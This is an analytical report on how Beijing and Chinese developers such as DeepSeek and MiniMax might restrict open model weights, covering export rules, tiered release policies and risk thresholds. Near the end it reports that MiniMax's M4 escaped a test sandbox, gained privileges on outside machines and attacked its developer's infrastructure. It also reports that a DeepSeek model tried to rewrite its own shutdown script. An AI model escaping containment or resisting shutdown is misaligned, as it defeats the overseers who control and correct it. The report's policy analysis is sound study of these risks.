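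ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes three scenarios for Chinese AI governance. In the first, "Let It Rip", releases continue. The second, "China's Glasswing", is apparently named after Anthropic's programme for limited access to Mythos, and the third is full nationalisation. Tiered governance is closest to the second, since it would treat one class of model differently without the state taking over the industry.

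CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), a July commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. It takes the commerce ministry's talks, where the strictest option was barring public release, as a sign that officials have begun to face this problem. In *China wants the world to use its AI*, Tan (2026) likewise saw China promoting its open models abroad while considering limits on access to the best ones.

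The forecast had not come true by mid-August. On 13 August, DeepSeek launched the official version of its open V4 Pro model and Alibaba published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model (Lv, 2026, *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*). If officials had a top tier in mind, they evidently didn't think these models belonged in it. The commerce ministry's draft export rules of October 2026, which place some models in separate tiers, brought the idea closer to law. After they appeared, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of models, but was not doing so.

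### The difficulty of drawing the line

A tiered system works only if someone can tell which tier a model belongs in before its developer publishes it. CNAS doubts that anyone can do this reliably. Without good ways to measure dangerous capabilities, officials will misjudge some models, and an open model that "clears a badly drawn line proliferates globally". Criminals anywhere could then adapt it to carry out cyberattacks or design biological weapons.

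Part of the difficulty is that a test shows only what a model did for the people who tested it. Webster notes that Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos depended on both a new model and a skilled team of security experts with enormous computing resources. A regulator with a smaller team, less computing power and only a few weeks might find little in an equally capable model. After release, thousands of people could work on the same weights for years, with better tools than the regulator had.

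Safeguards can also mislead testers. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns how well the developer trained it to refuse, but not what it could do for someone who removes that training. A test to inform a decision on open weights would therefore have to be run with the model's refusals removed. Even then, it would miss some problems. Özcan and colleagues report that standard evaluations often fail to detect when fine-tuning has made a model less safe.

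Regulators could avoid such tests by using a number that is easy to check, such as a model's size, though size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A size limit would therefore separate models for phones from those near the frontier, but it would be much less useful for choosing between two large models. Developers also keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable, so a limit set this year could let through a dangerous model next year.

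Huang Li's negative list avoids numbers, but the word "could" creates a similar problem. Almost any model that writes good code can find some vulnerabilities. Read literally, the criterion would require officials to forbid many models that Chinese companies have already published, including some that defenders use to repair their own software. A narrower reading would require officials to decide how many vulnerabilities a model must find, how serious they must be, and how much help a human expert may give, and so to make the measurements that the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

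In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that other countries had no agreed standards for China to borrow. One company could freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release. They warned that people might learn that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after it had been released and misused. A few months later, Sheehan and Singer wrote that the science of measuring AI risks was immature everywhere, and that China was behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

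It is also worse to approve a dangerous model by mistake than to hold back a harmless one. Officials cannot undo the release of a dangerous model, but they can let a developer publish a harmless one a month later, and the damage from the delay is mostly lost business and prestige. This is a good reason to set the threshold low when the evidence is unclear, but a low threshold would hold back many useful models and give up some of the foreign influence that tiers are meant to preserve.

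### Living with an imperfect line

Özcan and colleagues, who propose tiers for open models in general, would put the burden of proof on developers. Developers would publish a model only when they had credible evidence that its risks could be managed. If they were unsure, they would wait, so nobody would need to measure exactly how dangerous the model was.

Applying this rule to every model would nearly halt Chinese open-source AI. Regulators could more practically use a rough measure, such as training compute, to pick out the few most powerful models each year and require evidence of safety only for those. Errors in the measure would matter less because officials would use it to choose which models to examine, not which to ban. It could still miss some dangerous models. The approach also depends on Chinese officials accepting delays to the country's best models, and as of September 2026 their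 guidance put innovation first.

Because China is slightly behind the United States, officials in Beijing could also decide which models to hold back without predicting from test scores which abilities matter. Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI produces some extraordinary danger, American developers will probably encounter it first. In August 2026, the common view in Silicon Valley was that the leading Chinese open models were about six months behind. That gap would give officials time to see what went wrong and to stop the release of a Chinese model that was about to match the American one that had caused trouble.

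Officials might also keep a model open if it had specific protections. Webster suggests they could learn from American responses and require developers to remove dangerous biological information from the training data, for example, or train the model to refuse certain questions. Removing the information suits open weights better, because users can easily undo refusals but have to find missing knowledge somewhere else. Officials might judge such measures good enough for China even if foreign safety researchers did not. In that case they would mostly use the middle tier, open release with required protections, and the top tier of models held back entirely might stay empty for some time.

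Webster also doubts that Beijing would act on a model's capability alone. An attacker needs skill, computing power and a motive as well as a model, and China's networks were already vulnerable to foreign intelligence agencies. Officials might tolerate a model that scored high on a hacking test if they thought the people able to exploit it already had better tools. But they might restrict a weaker model after an attack on a Chinese power grid. Such decisions would be political as well as technical, and developers would have trouble predicting them.

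The benefit of trailing American labs depends on the size of the gap. The Strategist mentions estimates that a Chinese lab could be as little as four months away from a model like Mythos. In that time, American researchers would have to discover a danger and make it public, and Chinese officials would have to agree on a response and order it before a developer released its weights. Developers can also catch up in one skill while remaining behind in others, as Moonshot did when Kimi K3 took first place for web-page coding. If a Chinese model were the first to reach some dangerous ability, officials would have no American example and would have to rely on their own tests.

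## The view that restriction will come from rivalry and control, not safety

A Chinese model capable enough to be dangerous would also be valuable, and Beijing might hold it back mainly because it is valuable. Officials spent much of 2026 trying to keep AI companies, researchers and know-how in China, and analysts who stress rivalry expect them to try to keep model weights there too. On this view, officials will mention safety when they restrict a release, and some may mean it, but they would have restricted it even without safety concerns.

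### The commerce ministry's talks with developers

Much of the evidence comes from closed-door talks that the commerce ministry held in the early summer of 2026. The fullest account is a Reuters report of 7 July, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Attendees included the planning commission, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters relied on three people who knew about the discussions but were not authorised to speak to the press, and it did not attribute every point to all three.

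| What Reuters reported | Sources |
|---|---|
| Officials and companies discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| The possible limits covered both closed models and more open ones | Two |
| The scope was still under discussion, and the limits might apply only to future models | Two |
| Officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos | Two |
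| Leaking or stealing proprietary AI technology might become an offence under the national security law | One |
| Officials might restrict who can fund Chinese AI start-ups | One |

Reuters could not establish when or whether the limits would take effect. The two government bodies and the three companies did not answer its questions.

Reuters also could not learn how the restrictions would work. It looked for hints in the tiers that legal scholars had proposed in May at the Supreme People's Court roundtable. Some later accounts confuse the scholars' proposal with the ministry's discussions. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, presents a graded scheme as part of the ministry's own discussions. The range of options that Gradient Flow described, from light registration to keeping models in China, may have the same problem.

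The proposed offence of leaking AI technology would matter only for models a company had kept private. Safety researchers also want labs to protect dangerous models from theft, but Reuters's source spoke of proprietary technology in general, which would include harmless models with clever designs.

Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that ministry officials were asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and leading start-ups. The report cited two people involved, according to The Standard's *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*. The ministry had discussed limits on letting foreign users download model weights and on sending important training data abroad. It had also asked whether to stop foreign companies such as Qualcomm and TSMC from producing advanced chips based on Chinese designs. The measures might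 go into the next revision of the export catalogue, but officials were still weighing the companies' responses.

The chip proposal is hard to explain as a safety measure, because a chip designed by Alibaba is no more dangerous if a Taiwanese factory makes it. Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies* points out an industrial benefit: the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have enough orders to pay for its research and expansion. However, Chinese companies would lose the better hardware they can get from TSMC. Since officials were considering the limits on weights alongside this proposal, they probably had industrial reasons for those limits too.

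Foreign customers would keep hosted access to the models under these proposals, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). This fits several motives equally well, because a developer that keeps the weights can block dangerous requests, charge for use and prevent competitors from studying them. The focus on foreign downloads is better evidence of a motive other than safety, since a criminal in China could do as much harm with the weights as one abroad. But a download page cannot reliably keep foreigners out, and Chinese users could pass on their copies, so officials who wanted only to exclude foreigners might have to end public release for everyone. Outsiders could easily mistake that for a safety rule.

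### Companies, money and people

Beijing had been tightening its control over the AI industry for several months before the talks. The best-known case is Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks for users with little supervision. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's planning commission ordered the parties to undo the deal.

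The order gave no reasons. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) quotes its single line, which said the commission would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations". The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, perhaps to reach the Chinese business behind the company's foreign registration.

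Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* reports that the commission used a national security review it had never publicly used before. That review covers transactions inside China, so it was legally doubtful whether it applied to a company in Singapore, and it was unclear how Beijing could enforce the order. The deal still collapsed, and by early September Manus was operating independently again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

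Concern about misuse is unlikely to explain the order. Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was buying a product and a team rather than a dangerous model it couldn't get elsewhere. Had Beijing let Manus go, other founders might have followed. Trivium asks what would then stop a more important company, such as DeepSeek, from leaving. It also warns that too harsh a response could deter founders from starting companies in China at all.

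Officials were also controlling US investment and foreign travel. In April, Moonshot and another developer, StepFun, were reportedly among the companies that had received guidance on US investment, and ByteDance was told to get clearance before letting US investors buy existing shares, according to ICTbusiness' *China Plans to Restrict US Tech Investments*. In May, people familiar with the matter said leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) describes the aim as protecting Chinese technology and catching up with the United States.

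On 1 June the State Council published a regulation on outbound investment, which took effect a month later. Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) calls it the first State Council regulation devoted to the subject. The regulation gives the government a general legal basis for forcing companies to undo completed deals abroad. Premier Li Qiang had signed it on 5 May, eight days after the Manus order, so officials must have been working on it before the order. In a joint question-and-answer statement, the justice ministry, the planning commission and the commerce ministry said it was needed because of rising geopolitical risk and fiercer international competition.

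The regulation also makes the export catalogue harder to evade. According to Free Malaysia Today's *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), it bars investors from getting around an export ban by sending engineers abroad, giving technical guidance across the border or training foreign staff. If officials listed the technology behind a frontier model, its developer could not simply move the team to Singapore and continue its work there.

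None of these measures stopped a company from publishing weights, however. In the summer of 2026, anyone in California could download DeepSeek's latest open model, even though a DeepSeek researcher might need permission to fly there. Officials may have seen no contradiction, because a company that publishes its weights still keeps the training data, code and experience it needs to build the next model. The measures are therefore good evidence that Beijing guards its AI industry, but weaker evidence that it thinks weights need guarding. The July reports on the ministry's talks are the main sign that it had begun to think so.

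### What happened with TikTok's algorithm

Beijing has previously used the export catalogue in a contest with Washington over software. In August 2020, President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Much of the app's value lay in the algorithm that chooses which videos each user sees. On 28 August, the commerce and science ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. The technologies they restricted included the personalised recommendation of information based on data analysis, a description that closely matched TikTok's algorithm.

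Under the new entry, ByteDance needed a licence to transfer the algorithm, so Chinese officials could veto any deal that included it. The entry did not mention ByteDance or forbid a sale. A day later, the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who suggested that ByteDance study the new list and consider whether to suspend its negotiations. ByteDance promised to comply, and the sale never went through.

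American politicians worried that ByteDance, and through it the Chinese government, could influence what Americans watched. The Chinese restriction did nothing to address that danger, because it helped ByteDance keep control of the algorithm. TikTok's foreign users still got recommendations from the same system, just as foreign customers would keep hosted access to Chinese models under the July 2026 proposals.

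Beijing later used its veto as leverage in trade talks with the United States. In September 2025, Chinese officials accepted a framework that included licensing the algorithm, and a new American joint venture took over the business in January 2026. If officials had listed the algorithm because they thought it was too dangerous to export, better trade terms would have given them little reason to change position.

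This precedent shows that the ministries can change the catalogue within weeks when they want leverage over a particular transaction. It applies less directly to open weights. ByteDance had a known buyer and a contract, so officials could delay their decision and ask for something in return. They would have no such leverage once a model was free to download. A government that wanted bargaining power over a model would have to block its release and then find someone willing to pay for access.

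In July 2025, the ministries added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries to the catalogue. CSET takes this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. The best Chinese AI models, by contrast, trail the best American ones, which weakens the rivalry argument. An American laboratory might learn some methods for saving computing power from a Chinese model's weights, but it would not get a model more capable than its own. The rivalry motive would be stronger if China took the lead, which may be why the officials at the July talks were thinking about future models.

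### The alarm over Mythos

Rivalry explains only part of what Reuters reported. Two of its sources said that Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests, and also feared the ability of Mythos to exploit software vulnerabilities. The second fear does not depend on rivalry, because an attack on a hospital's computers is a safety problem whether a criminal or a foreign intelligence agency carries it out.

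FDD concludes from the talks that Beijing is increasingly concerned about the cyber capabilities of its own AI sector. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the officials in Reuters's account feared an American model. Keeping Chinese model weights within China would not protect the country from Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, drew a different lesson from the threat, saying China needed to develop its own Mythos.

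But Zhou's proposal also raises a safety concern. If a Chinese company built such a model and published the weights, criminals and foreign agencies could use it to search for flaws in Chinese networks. Officials would have good reason to give it to Chinese defenders first and keep it from everyone else. They might also want to keep it for Chinese hackers to use against other countries, in which case withholding the weights would serve both safety and rivalry.

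Beijing may also have been copying Washington. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, its model for the general public. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted US organisations could use Mythos. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says Beijing likely wants a similar way to control dangerous tools. It describes the American controls as covering access at home and abroad. If China copied the domestic part, rivalry would be a poor explanation, since China can keep a technology from the United States without restricting its own citizens' access.

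The American order also had mixed motives, so it would not be unusual for a Chinese rule to have them. FDD attributes the order to the models' hacking capabilities, while Reuters reported that the administration was concerned about misuse by foreign military intelligence.

Some diplomatic evidence suggests that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) describes the channel as a way to give notice of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two governments disagree about almost everything else in AI, so they would be unlikely to set up such a channel unless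 they thought these incidents could happen. But the channel doesn't commit either side to withholding a model, so it is only weak evidence that Beijing would restrict open weights for safety reasons.

### One word for safety and security

Official statements do not settle whether Beijing would restrict releases for safety or for control, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. English translators have to choose one word, which can suggest a distinction that Chinese readers would not see. TC260's guidance is known in English as the AI Safety Governance Framework, while the tests that public chatbots must pass are usually called security assessments. The original titles use *anquan* for both.

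Since 2014, Xi's national security doctrine has covered subjects from political stability and the economy to biology and AI. An official trained in this doctrine might see an engineered virus, a stolen chip design and an online protest as threats to the same thing, and might call a model a threat to *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", without distinguishing among these dangers.

One more specific Chinese term is *shikong*, or loss of control, which Xi used in July. Webster, citing Sheehan, cautions that it has other meanings here besides the one it sounds like, AI systems escaping human direction, though it would certainly include that. In October, the commerce ministry answered reporters' questions about its draft catalogue, which covers AI, biomedicine and solar power, and spoke of preventing technology from getting out of control and spreading improperly (CCTV News, 2026).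 For solar technology, at least, the phrase must mean that China could lose control over who has it.

The ministry was more specific about AI, naming malicious code and keeping AI under human control among its concerns. These details are better evidence than general promises of *anquan* (safety or security) because they identify harms officials could test for. But they don't show how much each concern influenced the decision.

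### Evidence that could separate the motives

Outsiders can learn more from what officials do with particular models, especially models that are dangerous or valuable but not both. A small model that helped people design toxins might have little commercial value and no importance to China's competition with the United States. If officials stopped its release, safety would be the natural explanation. A very good video generator might earn a great deal and pose little risk of mass harm. If officials let Chinese companies have its weights but kept them from foreigners, they would probably be protecting an industry. The talks reported as of July 2026 concerned only the "most advanced" models, which are likely to be both valuable and dangerous, so restricting them would reveal less about officials' motives.

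Exceptions to export restrictions can also show the motive behind them. In October, the commerce ministry promised to make some technology exports easier between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. The promise covered shared technology, training and rule-making, and may never apply to a dangerous model. If it did, officials would be choosing recipients for their political ties, because a model's weights are no safer in a friendly country.

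It would also help to know why officials remove a technology from the catalogue. The ministry said it would remove technologies that were no longer advanced. This sounds like a test of competitiveness, because an old hacking tool can still do damage. But it could also be a safety judgment, since releasing one more tool adds little risk once equally capable ones are available everywhere. The two motives would lead to different decisions if a Chinese technology fell behind while its foreign rivals remained closed. Criminals could not easily get an equivalent, so a regulator worried about misuse would keep the restriction, while one concerned with China's lead would have no reason to.

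Finally, a government serious about preventing misuse would need more than export controls. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work on open weights only at the right chokepoints. To prevent harm, officials would also have to restrict dangerous weights inside China, even when no American company was trying to buy the developer and no trade negotiation was under way.

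## The view that developers will hold back weights themselves

The fourth view is that Chinese developers will withhold the weights of their strongest models before Beijing orders them to. Withholding weights requires no export law and keeps them from people both in China and abroad. Some developers were already selling models only through hosted access for commercial reasons. In the first week of December 2026, DeepSeek and MiniMax, two well-known open-weight developers, also announced limits that they described as safety measures.

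### What a developer earns by closing or opening

ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed and offers them through its own apps and cloud service. Its apps already had a huge audience, so it had little need to attract users by giving weights away. China's AI start-ups did need to, and according to ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades*, they released weights to win over developers who would otherwise have used OpenAI or Anthropic. On this account, a company has less reason to give its models away once it has customers.

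Some developers have launched closed models and still published weights later. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, had published the weights of M2 and M2.5 under permissive licences, but in the spring of 2026 it launched M2.7 only as a hosted model. It later published M2.7's weights too. Zhipu released a closed model, GLM-5 Turbo, and went on to publish the weights of GLM 5.2. A developer may sometimes keep a model closed at launch only to sell access before customers can download it.

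Alibaba's record is also mixed. It sells its flagship Qwen3-Max only through an API, and ciw.news, citing VentureBeat, relayed reports that the Qwen team was turning to proprietary development after senior leaders left. The timing suggests a dispute inside Alibaba over how open to be, though the leaders may have left for other reasons. If so, the advocates of closed models did not win outright, because in August Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

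In July, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argued on security grounds for keeping frontier AI open to all. The reasoning, according to The Next Web, is that many independent people examining a system will find its flaws faster than a small team working in private. After Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts similarly argued in an open letter that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway. The Next Web also notes that Zhipu profits from openness, since its models spread around the world because they were free. And Zhipu doesn't apply the security argument to all its models, since it kept GLM-5 Turbo closed even though outsiders could have looked for flaws in it too.

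The size of the newest models makes the commercial choice harder to predict. MiniMax's latest, M4, has 2.74 trillion parameters, so few customers could run it themselves even with the weights. Cloud companies could, and they could sell access without having paid for its training. One defence is to run the model more cheaply than they can. MiniMax designed M4 to keep most of its working memory on solid-state drives instead of scarce high-speed chip memory. MiniMax calculates that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chips has three times the throughput of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's much more powerful GB300. A developer with that kind of advantage can publish its weights and still keep many of its paying customers.

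Training costs, however, give companies a reason to hold back weights. For M4, MiniMax used 20 per cent as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, as on pretraining. It plans to raise the share to 50 per cent in future versions, according to Antipov (2026), in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*. A company that spends more on each model needs more revenue from it, and Meinhardt and colleagues are uncertain whether the ways Chinese companies earn money from open weights will last. The Strategist expects some Chinese models to close and others to stay open, which is roughly what had happened by the autumn of 2026 without safety rules playing a part.

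### DeepSeek's rules for its own releases

DeepSeek was the main holdout when other companies began closing models in the spring, so its decision to set conditions for publishing weights matters more than most other companies' decisions. It had also said very little about safety. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks, but outsiders could not find out what the evaluation covered or when it took place.

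On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the potential of the most capable general-purpose models to cause large-scale harm. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy covers risks from powerful abilities with both good and harmful uses, over a model's whole life. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) says DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework.

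The fullest English account of DeepSeek's document is ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek begins by committing to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. It then sets separate approvals for hosted access and published weights, so a model approved for the website and API does not automatically qualify for download.

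DeepSeek assesses four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological harm
- harmful manipulation, such as persuading or deceiving people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without human direction.

In each area, DeepSeek's staff evaluate what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well protective measures work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model but is less reassuring for published weights, since fine-tuning can change a model's tendencies.

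DeepSeek then compares the model's abilities with those of the strongest model anyone can download at the time and the leading closed models available through an API. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model one of three levels in each risk area.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
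| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Carry out a red-line analysis, reduce the risks, test without filters, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Show and document a safety margin below the red line, and get the committee's approval |

The filters on DeepSeek's website stay on its servers when it releases a model's weights. DeepSeek therefore plans to test every candidate for open release in all four areas with the filters off, so that evaluators see roughly the system a downloader would get. The tests would still understate the risk unless evaluators also removed the model's own refusals.

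In the red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how much risk remains after its protective measures and whether that risk is acceptable. For an L3 model, it has to find a sufficient gap between the remaining risk and the red line, and record it in writing. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. It also intends to weigh benefits to defenders, who can use downloaded models on their own networks and build new safety tools with them.

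DeepSeek's ethics committee for AI science and technology has to approve any open release at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires safety evaluators to be organisationally independent of the people who manage releases.

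### One dangerous skill in an otherwise ordinary model

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that finds and exploits security holes as well as the best model OpenAI or Anthropic sells, but is worse than the best downloadable model at chemistry and biology, at manipulating people, and at acting outside human control. It would be L3 in cyberattack and L1 in the other three areas.

DeepSeek classifies each of the four areas separately and ignores overall benchmark rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Nobody can publish only the harmless part of a set of weights, so the L3 result determines what happens to the whole model, even though its average across the four areas might look unremarkable.

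DeepSeek could still offer the model through its API if it passed the separate review for hosted services. Before publishing the weights, its evaluators would switch off the filters and measure how much the model helped an attacker. Their red line might be a model that lets a beginner break into a well-defended network. If this model needed an expert to guide it at every step, they might find a comfortable margin, and the committee could approve the release even at L3. They would have no margin to document if the model did nearly all the work alone.

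DeepSeek could then try to remove the dangerous skill, but breaking software draws on much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Removing the skill could therefore weaken the abilities customers pay for. The company might prefer to wait. If a foreign developer released a much better closed model six months later, DeepSeek's model would drop to L2 without having changed. If Moonshot then published stronger weights, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1, and the company could release it after a standard assessment.

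### MiniMax's restricted release of M4

MiniMax launched M4 on the same day DeepSeek published its policy. The company ranks M4 among the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models on most of the tasks it measured, though Antipov notes that it admits M4 lags considerably behind the leading foreign models. Unlike DeepSeek, MiniMax was dealing with a model it had already built.

*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax disclosed in general terms what M4 had done during testing and training. The model broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. It found and repaired many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that companies use in their products. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape from a sandbox (a sealed test environment), gain greater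 privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defences as a result.

MiniMax says it restricted some of these capabilities in the public version and will provide them separately to a limited number of "compliant domestic research institutions". *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026), from the crypto-market news site CoinLab, describes a full "cyber edition" for vetted institutions and a public edition with weaker attack skills. The article relies on other outlets' reports.

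At the launch, MiniMax promised to publish M4's weights within a few weeks, according to 爱范儿's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). How well this restriction works will depend on how MiniMax weakened the public version. Server-side filters and trained refusals would do little once the weights were public. A version that never learned the most advanced attack techniques would be safer to publish, but an expert team with enough computing power might still teach it some of them. MiniMax could avoid the problem by publishing later, after defenders had used the full version to find and repair flaws, although a few weeks is very little time for that.

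MiniMax has been stricter with another model. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that in November the company published papers and code for cryptographic attacks that an internal model had helped discover. According to CoinLab, this model, called MIM, solved 55 of 94 unsolved problems in a public code-breaking challenge. The targets were research and competition designs and did not include the standard methods that protect most internet traffic. MiniMax has released neither weights nor an API for MIM, though qualified researchers can ask for access by email. This is a case of a Chinese developer withholding a model, but MIM is a research system, and MiniMax gave up far less revenue by keeping it private than it would by withholding a flagship.

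The word "domestic" in M4's terms makes the motive harder to identify. Vetting serves safety by reducing the chance that a criminal gets the full model, but excluding every foreign institution, however trustworthy, does not obviously make the release safer. MiniMax may find Chinese laboratories easier to check, may want to avoid trouble with export officials, or may prefer that Chinese defenders find flaws before foreign ones do.

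### What Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot disclosed

Much less is publicly known about the other large developers. Ma writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly disclosed new safety restrictions" to curb misuse, but does not describe any of them. They could include blocking more requests on a hosted service or checking who opens an account, neither of which would affect people who download the weights. Ma's account is therefore not enough to show that these three companies have adopted limits like DeepSeek's.

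Alibaba was also still publishing weights. On 4 December, TechNode listed a story that the company had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters, roughly one-seventieth as many as the Qwen3.8 model it published in August. Alibaba could release small models while keeping large ones private, so this release is weak evidence of what it will do with its next flagship.

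### Whether the limits would hold

DeepSeek's own employees would evaluate the model, judge the margin and approve the release. Separating evaluators from release managers should help, but both groups work for a company that gains from launching a strong model on time. Outside experts take part only when the committee invites them. 刘 writes that it remains to be seen whether companies in a competitive industry will strictly enforce their own safety promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

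DeepSeek also sets no numerical limits, so experts decide how much risk remains and how wide the margin should be. This is defensible because a fixed test score can go out of date within months and a developer can train a model to pass a known test. But without a number, two honest committees could reach opposite decisions about the same model, and outsiders would have trouble showing that either had broken the rule.

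Publication would make up for some of this. DeepSeek promises that the official description of each new model will state which risks it evaluated and why it released the model. It does not promise to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, so readers may learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient without being able to check how it reached that conclusion. If DeepSeek withholds a model, it may not publish a statement at all, and outsiders might never learn why it withheld the model.

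Another weakness is that a model's level depends on what other companies have released. Each time a rival publishes a stronger open model, more of DeepSeek's models fall into L1, where they need no red-line analysis. This follows from a sensible idea about marginal risk, that a release adds little danger if criminals can already download something better. But when several companies apply this idea, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. If a rival published a model that DeepSeek itself considered too dangerous to release, DeepSeek could then publish anything slightly weaker. The second model would also add some danger, since it might be cheaper to run or fail in different ways.

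Progress in closed models loosens the rule at its strictest level, L3, which applies only to a model that matches the leading closed systems in some risk area. Chinese developers mostly trail those systems, and a steady lag would keep most of DeepSeek's models out of L3 even as all models became more dangerous. L3 would matter mainly if DeepSeek caught up overall or in one skill, as in the cyberattack example. L2 is likely to matter more often, because DeepSeek will usually aim to make a new flagship at least as good as any model people can already download.

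Even so, the policy doesn't seem to be just an excuse for charging customers. A company that wanted only to protect its revenue would hold back the models that sell best. Under DeepSeek's levels, great skill with toxins counts against release, though few customers would pay for it, but being the world's best model at translation or ordinary office work does not. Safety and revenue motives are hardest to separate for cyberattack, since a model that excels at attacking software is probably also a very good programmer.

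As of 8 December, DeepSeek was not known to have withheld a model under the new policy. MiniMax had restricted M4 but still planned to publish its weights. The evidence suggests that developers will add conditions and delays to their strongest releases, but not yet that they will stop publishing the weights.

### Whether officials asked for them

There is no public evidence that the state ordered or requested either company's limits. Liu Wei, a laboratory director at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, called the new rules "self-initiated" and told Ma that they meant stricter thresholds for frontier models, not an end to open source. Ma's article appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper that had reason to present Chinese companies as responsible. Liu also did not claim to know what the companies and officials had discussed.

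Officials could have influenced developers without giving an order. The commerce ministry had been discussing limits on the best models with developers since June, although press reports named only Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. By late October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had cleared export procedures for their models, according to state media reports cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Both companies would have known that officials were watching their releases and that they could have lost that approval after an accident with an open model. In 2025, experts told DIGITIMES that official vigilance about AI risks made Chinese companies keep quiet about those risks. DeepSeek published 12 pages on the subject, which suggests that it expected no objection from Beijing.

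Other pressures could explain the policy without any official involvement. About a week earlier, outside testers had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script. The company also drew on red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which two Chinese research organisations wrote. The policy's four risk areas closely match the systemic risks named in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, so DeepSeek may have had European regulators and customers in mind. American companies had also set an example. 刘 mentions that OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed training its next model until January.

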